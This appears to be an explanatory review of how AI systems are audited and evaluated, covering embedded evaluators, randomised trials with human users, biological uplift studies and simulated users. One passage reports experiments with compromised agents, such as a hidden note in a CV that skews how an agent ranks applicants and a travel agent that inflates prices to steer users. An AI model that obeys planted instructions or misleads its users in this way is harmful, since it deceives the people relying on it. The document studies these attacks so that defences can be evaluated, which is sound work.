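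Three of the experts thought that differences in auditors' skills or judgement could lead to errors. Two wanted auditors to keep working with the organisation after the audit, and the organisation to commit to improving wherever it scored badly. One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside audit of this kind. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies currently lack the incentive to do so. They suggest starting audits early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

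### A survey of 128 practitioners

Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people they had found on LinkedIn and the code-sharing site GitHub to take a survey on robustness audits. They received 143 responses and kept 128. Of those 128 respondents, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 listed auditing or assessment among the activities they had taken part in. More than half were aged 18 to 24.

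Between 72% and 88% of respondents agreed with each of the 43 requirements for an audit. Respondents could easily agree that an audit should be independent, thorough and affordable because they did not have to choose between these qualities. Asking them to rank the requirements would have produced more useful results for an auditor with ten days and a small budget.

In written comments, one respondent named unclear access and a shortage of guidance that doesn't depend on a particular tool as practical barriers. Others wanted auditors to limit their conclusions to what their access could support, or worried about overburdening low-risk systems. Respondents also suggested repeating audits on a schedule, after important changes and after incidents. Two pointed out that auditors often cannot examine components bought from other companies. The researchers had missed this problem in their literature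 review and added a 44th requirement to cover it.

### Time, computing power and control

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors of the most advanced models rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment, often get only days, and have a fraction of the developer's computing power, staff and specialised tools. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that outside evaluations typically happen only when a company agrees to them, or commissions and pays for them.

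More resources may not make evaluators independent if somebody else controls those resources. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used published documents to study 12 African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. They recorded who designed each project's tests and who controlled its computing power, data, funding and access to models. African researchers often supplied data, knowledge of languages and test tasks, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure. Where researchers designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure, they never achieved more than partial independence.

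The researchers found a similar division of work in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no document shows Kenya's institute running a model. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors, but that does not show whether they could have repeated the test without the other institutes. Documents can leave out some of the work, so the study is better evidence about formal roles than about who actually did what.

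### How much weight the complaints can bear

Auditors can report reliably on their working conditions, such as whether a company answered their questions, how long they had and whether anybody acted on the report. They are much less reliable about whether their audits find faults, because an auditor who misses a fault usually doesn't know it.

Interviews also depend on what people remember and choose to tell. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, partly because outsiders can seldom get permission to watch this work directly. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a method closer to direct observation, in which practitioners attack a system while thinking aloud, then look at records of other people's audits and explain what more they would need to know before acting on them. Researchers could also interview auditors after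 an experiment with planted faults and compare the auditors' explanations for missing a fault with the records of what they tried.

People who report a shortage may benefit from its being filled. More demand for trained auditors means more work for auditors, and the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped sponsor Kim and colleagues' study. But other evidence supports some of the complaints. Deeper access improved the detection of lies in experiments, and the Hugging Face investigators revised their report after each return visit. Skill matters too, since attacks chosen by an experienced red-teamer worked far more often than random ones. Common standards would make audits easier to compare, but there is much less evidence that they help auditors find faults.

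### Laws and pledges

Lawmakers are creating work for auditors before these shortages have been resolved. California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, it establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity, but an auditor could meet those standards and still miss most of the faults in a system.

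Other states have been considering similar schemes. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on a framework for verification organisations. If the commission recommended one, it also had to assess whether licensing the organisations was feasible. A bill introduced in July in the New York State Assembly (2026) covers outside verification of AI developers' compliance with transparency and safety requirements and would bar large developers' affiliates from acting as verifiers.

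In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers that break their obligations could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Owotogbe and colleagues note that such rules set expectations but don't include a method for auditing a system against them.

A legal duty to commission audits may also achieve little if lawmakers define it badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says New York City's law on hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

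On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models during and after training. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

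### The open letter on embedded evaluators

Six days after Amodei's announcement, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the heads of several evaluation organisations, and Hoda Heidari, one of Kim's co-authors. The signatories wanted every frontier AI company to embed evaluators, on five conditions.

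| Subject | What the signatories want | What the letter leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on their findings. | Whether a company may pay a fixed fee |
| Different viewpoints | Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. | Who chooses the organisations |
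| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, terms, findings and evidence, and can speak directly to the board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit. | Who decides whether an interest is critical |
| Non-interference | Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding. | Where the money comes from |
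| Access | Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to employees one-to-one. Companies may protect data belonging to customers and other third parties. | Who settles disputes about access |

The signatories describe embedding evaluators in companies as supplementing other outside oversight, not replacing it. They call their list of conditions incomplete and want such conditions standardised and enforced. Many run organisations that could do this work, so they have an interest in companies hiring embedded evaluators, but some of their conditions would limit what those organisations could earn.

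On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so whether it would meet the letter's first condition depends on how much of that business involves Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

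A team from METR followed in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of its conclusions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

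### The case for working inside the company

Evaluators who see only the finished model are too late to catch some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Safety can also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to warnings, neither of which an outsider can check by only sending prompts.

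Embedded evaluators can also work faster because they don't have to negotiate a new visit whenever they find something unexpected. They can ask the engineer who ran an experiment about it while the engineer still remembers it and the records still exist.

Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made this case, but its argument about timing is still sound, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, an embedded evaluator might not have looked at that model either, so the breach supports early access without showing that embedded evaluators would have prevented it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research accepts that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

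### Cultural capture, redaction and staffing

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who share an office with a company's staff may adopt the staff's assumptions and find it harder to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, made the same point about auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays.

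Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that even a million documents would be useless to them without it. The conversations that make an audit informative can therefore make the auditor less impartial. Companies could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by rotating evaluators or by having colleagues who never visit the company review the evaluators' conclusions.

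Amodei reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo said that anyone who puts this in a first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei also wrote that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but this did not reassure Edwards, who predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

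METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave some support to both sides. METR published its main conclusions freely and openly disagreed with part of the company's risk report, so being close to the company had not silenced it. But Anthropic's redactions left readers unable to check METR's assessment, even though the company could not veto it. The open letter might not have prevented this, because Anthropic could plausibly say the redactions protected intellectual property or public safety. An outside arbiter with access to the full text could decide whether each redaction was justified, but the letter does not propose one.

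Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot properly examine work that none of them understands. A team of six could not meet that standard at a company the size of Anthropic. The standard may be too strict for an audit of one claim, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, but it is reasonable for a team that has to judge the company's overall safety.

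### Who pays the evaluators, and who they know

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this does not make it independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to stop assessing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Independent funding would not prevent this, since a company that dislikes an evaluator can still end the arrangement. Evaluators would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw, probably one established by law.

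In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the wider network behind the open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, many of which grew with money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI safety. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three types of organisation. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for one of the charities.

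Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that certain donors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He answers that such facts may clear individuals, but the public also has to trust the structure. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement between oil companies, charities and the organisations that inspect them.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to write down any potential conflicts and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't give them a less conflicted alternative. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who know how to examine these models, because they learned by working at AI companies or for organisations that the same charities fund.

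The map of connections shows where influence is possible, but not whether it changed any finding or in which direction. Friends at an AI company might make an evaluator lenient, while a donor worried about human extinction might reward alarming results. If companies followed the letter's second condition, readers could check for such effects. Evaluators with different backers could examine the same claim with the same access, write their reports separately and publish them side by side.

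## Controlled experiments with human users

Even evaluators with the same access as a company's employees can misjudge its product, because many failures depend on how users respond to the product's output. For example, an online shop might require a member of staff to approve any refund above £100. If its AI assistant recommends one the customer isn't owed, the shop loses money only if the employee approves it.

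### Why a model's error rate is not enough

When a harm requires a person to act on a model's error, its probability is

P(harm) = P(the model errs) × P(the person fails to catch the error)

Suppose the assistant sends staff 1,000 refund recommendations, 2% of which are wrong, and staff approve 40% of the wrong ones. The shop makes 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 8 wrong payments. It then switches to a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. Because staff now rarely see a mistake, they stop reading closely and approve 90% of the wrong recommendations. The shop now makes 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9 wrong payments. An audit of the model alone would show that the error rate had halved, but not that wrong payments had increased.

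These numbers are invented, but people do seem to check a system's work less as it continues to perform well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, describe interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Auditors need the miss rate for the kinds of error that the model actually makes. An employee will probably catch a £90,000 refund for a pair of socks, but may well approve a £130 refund for a parcel that the customer falsely reports missing. The formula also leaves out cases in which the model is right but the person still goes wrong, by ignoring its advice or not giving it the facts it needs. To measure any of this, researchers have to watch people use the system.

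### How a randomised trial identifies an effect

Suppose the shop offers its staff an AI adviser that comments on each refund, and the employees who use it approve fewer wrong refunds than those who don't. The adviser may have helped, or the most careful employees may have been the most likely to use it. The shop can't find out by watching one employee, because nobody can handle the same request for the first time both with and without the adviser.

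In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which participants get the adviser. The two groups will then be alike on average in carefulness, experience and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their results must come from the adviser or from luck in how the groups were drawn.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If 60 of 100 employees with the adviser catch a wrong refund, compared with 50 of 100 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the adviser might slightly reduce the share of employees who catch the error or increase it substantially.

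Randomisation makes the comparison fair at the start, but it can become biased later. People in one group may drop out more often, or pass what they learn to the other group. Scorers may favour one group, so researchers often don't tell them which participants had the AI. Researchers also normally analyse everyone as part of the group they were randomly assigned to. If they moved employees who never opened the adviser into the comparison group, they would again be comparing people who had made different choices.

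### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS site.

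Each participant read one or two of ten invented cases, written as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the cases directly to the models.

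| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The differences between the groups on courses of action were small enough to be due to chance. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

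In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66–73% of the time, well below their score when given the whole case. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

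People made further errors when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists. The gap was much smaller on the question about courses of action, which allowed only one answer, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance.

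### What the cheaper tests predicted

Developers usually test models' medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues found 236 questions about the relevant conditions in MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model. The models' exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. But the scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, so they didn't indicate which cases people would find hardest. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

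The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They were also far too uniform, with all ten choosing correctly or all ten choosing wrongly in 26 of 30 combinations of case and model. Their results only weakly predicted which courses of action real people would get right, and did not predict which conditions people would name.

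The trial took place between August and October 2024, and current models are far stronger than the three it tested. A model that asked patients about missing symptoms might avoid much of the loss. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might question a chatbot more carefully, or might panic and question it less. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current models. However, the most recent check of this kind found that exam scores were not reliable evidence that a model helps patients, and a developer who uses them to show that a new model does so is relying on the same measure.

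### Do people notice when an agent goes wrong?

In the medical trial, the models could often give the correct answer, but people failed to get it from them. Other experiments have measured the miss rate in the formula directly by giving people an AI agent that makes deliberate mistakes.

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

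If 61% of such defects are missed, an agent that introduced one in 5% of its tasks would leave a defect in the finished work for about 3% of tasks. This estimate is rough because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of tasks could have given a very different miss rate.

Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the defect as on those in which they didn't (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). The share of defects they fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier code actually performed. A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are too small to show how quickly people relax.

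An agent can also mislead its user because an attacker has compromised it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents in a simulated workplace. Each person did three of nine tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how an agent ranked job applicants. In another, an AI travel agent inflated one company's prices to steer the user towards a rival.

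Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% with a single warning at the start, 20% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work until the user dismissed it. Before the experiment, about three quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI.

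The comparison between the warnings is hard to trust because Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently. They describe balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but give 183, 60 and 60 beside the results. The published percentages fit the unequal groups, and only if they are shares of tasks rather than people. Every task also contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure how many participants would have suspected an honest agent, and a warning that made people suspicious of everything would have scored well. The experiment is better evidence that participants missed most of these attacks, since they did so under every kind of warning.

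### Asking permission

A user who notices a problem must also be able to stop it, so many agents ask for approval before they act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

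| How the assistant got permission | People | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved or refused every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user | 44 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference from the group with the model was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

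Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to them when the assistant asked. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that it asked about. They may have felt that their rules were already protecting them, but the experiment can't show this because the three designs differed in several ways.

Yan also extended recruitment for the group that set rules after random assignment ended, so some of its members may have differed from other participants from the start. Users may also welcome an action they didn't request. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. But even among people who decided on every action, about a third let it read private messages it didn't need to see. The shop's auditors therefore shouldn't assume that an approval screen stops most bad refunds. With the shop's agreement and no real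 money involved, they could add some wrong recommendations to an ordinary day's work and count how many of them the staff approve.

### Does AI make people more dangerous?

Red teams can establish that a model will answer questions about biological weapons, but not whether its answers would help anybody build one. Uplift studies measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people with only ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people using the AI. Its uplift ratio is the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

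*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a lesson in using AI, and the people who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

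Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

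Because so few people finished, the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. It therefore doesn't show that AI gives no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be dangerous, then check whether the results rule it out. This trial rules out a fivefold increase, their example, but not a doubling.

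Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. Yet the models often did better on their own than the novices who used them, much as in the medical trial. A novice can pass on a model's answer to a written question, but laboratory work also takes practical skills, such as keeping cells alive, and participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

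### Small trials and large conclusions

Most uplift studies are much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists earlier studies with people, including a 2025 laboratory study by Anthropic that had eight participants.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Ten used Beam, a new model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one. The developer acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that one participant's score was an outlier, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". The trial could not have shown that at any size, because every participant used AI. Kimi K3 was a sensible comparison for the narrower question of whether releasing Beam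 would add to what people could already get elsewhere, but ten people per group were too few to answer it.

An uplift ratio can also be unstable when few people succeed. If nobody in the internet group had finished the core tasks and one person with AI had, the ratio would have been infinite. That result could have come from one participant's luck, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the AI has given people a wholly new ability. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of people who succeeded along with the ratio.

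### Four problems that practitioners describe

Many of these studies are never published in full, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about what had gone wrong in the studies they ran. The interviews covered 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a trial splits 110 people evenly between two groups and about half of each group succeed, the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 percentage points either side of the measured difference. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect that would worry a regulator.

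In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* set out 33 guidelines for such trials, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The guidelines cover largely the same problems that the practitioners described.

| Problem | What practitioners propose | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Developers keep one version available for the whole study | Fix the version, and report it with the prompts and settings |
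| The control group uses AI anyway | Restricted laptops, blocked sites, monitoring, and an amnesty for people who admit to cheating | Monitor compliance, and randomise whole teams or classes if their members share what they learn |
| People differ in their skill with AI | Measure skill beforehand, balance it between the groups, or train everyone | State whether the results apply to novices or experts, and to people who are new to AI or used to it |
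| The tasks are unrealistic | A shared library of tasks, which experts have judged for realism | Check that the score reflects the ability in question, and limit the conclusions to the tasks and settings studied |

One practitioner in a cybersecurity study found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If a model changes during a trial for all participants at once, the trial still gives a fair estimate, but of the effect of a changing product. If the change affects only some participants, the results are harder to interpret. Using one version throughout avoids this, but the results may then apply to a model people have stopped using. Companies launched four new frontier models during Hong and colleagues' trial.

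In a post on the lessons of that trial, METR (2026) suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. If a later trial finds a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but not on one whose weights it has published, so trials on this schedule would come too late for open models.

Control groups are a bigger difficulty, because participants in them can easily use AI for free. Suppose AI raises people's success rate from 40% to 60%, but a quarter of the control group secretly use it. The control group's rate will be 45%, and the measured gain will be 15 points instead of 20. In a safety study, this error makes the AI look less dangerous than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the network and the laptops they gave participants. Only four of the 76 people in the internet group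 later admitted to using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Blocking websites doesn't help if people refuse to join the control group. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. A growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers may well gain the most from AI, so METR believes their absence makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. It called the results unreliable. Neither the practitioners' remedies nor the guidelines fully solve this problem. A company could instead release a new tool to some randomly chosen customers a few weeks before the rest, so that nobody would have to give up a tool they already used.

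Differences in participants' skill with AI matter most when a study is about rare and determined attackers. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of AI training, but 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their experiment, even though doing so might have helped them find mistakes. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that a novice who gained nothing from AI today might succeed after six months of practice. A trial with beginners is good evidence about beginners, but it may underestimate how much AI would help an attacker who practises for that long.

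No library of tasks can make these experiments fully realistic, because researchers can't ask people to build a real weapon. They have to use a safe substitute and argue that success at it predicts success at the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing the substitute first on other safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one. As an example threshold, they suggest that the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results. A substitute could meet that threshold and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, which seems a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

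### Which mistake is worse?

Proposals for better trials also differ on statistical standards. The May 2026 guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI has caused an effect, a tenth of the usual 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 but want a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, rather than the 80% that researchers often accept. Either change requires roughly 70% more participants than usual.

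The two proposals guard against different mistakes. A strict significance level makes it harder to report an effect that isn't there, which suits claims that AI makes doctors or programmers better. In a study of weapons, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, and a strict level makes it more likely unless the trial is also larger. A developer could run a small trial, fail to reach 0.005 and present that result as evidence of safety. When a study is used to claim safety, readers should consider whether an effect as large as the upper end of the confidence interval would be acceptable.

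### Why so few researchers study people

Safety researchers still rarely run experiments with people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why. Respondents generally agreed that such research was valuable, but said the main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Some also described pressure from supervisors or institutions.

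Researchers also disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with people less and worked less often with other disciplines, although several criticised their own field for reducing harm to a single score. Most respondents came through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in this kind of research than most researchers. Resistance in the wider field may therefore be stronger than the study suggests.

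Bo and colleagues point to an earlier case in which a field suffered because it neglected users. Researchers built tools that explain an AI system's decisions, assuming that people who understood the reasons would make better use of the advice. When others tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could lead users to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so lack of money is a good reason not to repeat it, but a weaker reason not to study people at all. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and Yan paid $10 each for sessions of about 11 minutes. Those sums exclude the researchers' time, and the team needs someone who knows how to design a trial. METR also considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost.

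## Tests with simulated users

Experiments with people take time and money, and it would be unethical to expose someone in a mental-health crisis to a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse. Auditors can avoid both problems with a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a human user, but they need to know how closely it behaves like one. The medical-advice trial gave early evidence that simulators can differ from people, since its simulated patients did better than its human participants and varied far less.

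### How a user simulator works

Suppose the online shop's auditors want to see how its assistant handles a customer who reports a missing parcel. They give the simulator a persona (a retired man who types short messages and quickly loses patience), a goal (a £130 refund) and some private information (his order number, and that a neighbour has the parcel). They also set rules for replying, such as giving the order number only if the assistant asks for it and ending the chat after two refusals.

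The simulator writes an opening message and the assistant answers. A program returns the conversation to the simulator, which writes the next message. This continues until the simulator ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. A judge then scores the result. The auditors can check the payment ledger for a refund, and they may also have a model rate how well the assistant treated the customer.

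The simulator, which plays the customer, can't see the shop's refund policy, and its instructions are hidden from the assistant. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) consider this separation essential because an assistant with all the facts could finish the task without asking the customer anything.

Some researchers write all the user's messages beforehand. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, turned 18 real cases of psychological harm into 2,160 scenarios and sent the same messages to four models. This makes the comparison fair, but the scripted user can't react to what a model says, even when it gives good advice. A simulator that reacts avoids this problem, but its conversations soon diverge, and as *Lost in Delusion* (2026) notes, the models are then no longer responding to the same history.

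Simulated users are cheaper than human testers. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting 909 conversations with real people, most of them lasting over 20 minutes, and estimated that simulation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. Auditors can also test every new version of an assistant with the same simulated customer, whereas a person would remember the task from an earlier test. Unlike the automated investigators that look for planted faults, a user simulator has to behave as a customer would, even when a customer would overlook the assistant's mistake.

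### The same tasks with people and with simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a customer-service benchmark with 451 people in place of its usual user simulator. The benchmark has 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, in which the agent has to follow the company's rules. The participants played the customer from written instructions, and all dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

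The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. An auditor who used the simulator with the highest success rate would have reported a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, or about two fifths fewer failures.

The simulators made the agent's job easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. Polite expressions appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed just those, then needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulators also used accusatory language less often than people did, and more often suggested another way to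 proceed. The researchers counted these reactions by matching words across all messages, so the counts don't show how users responded to particular mistakes.

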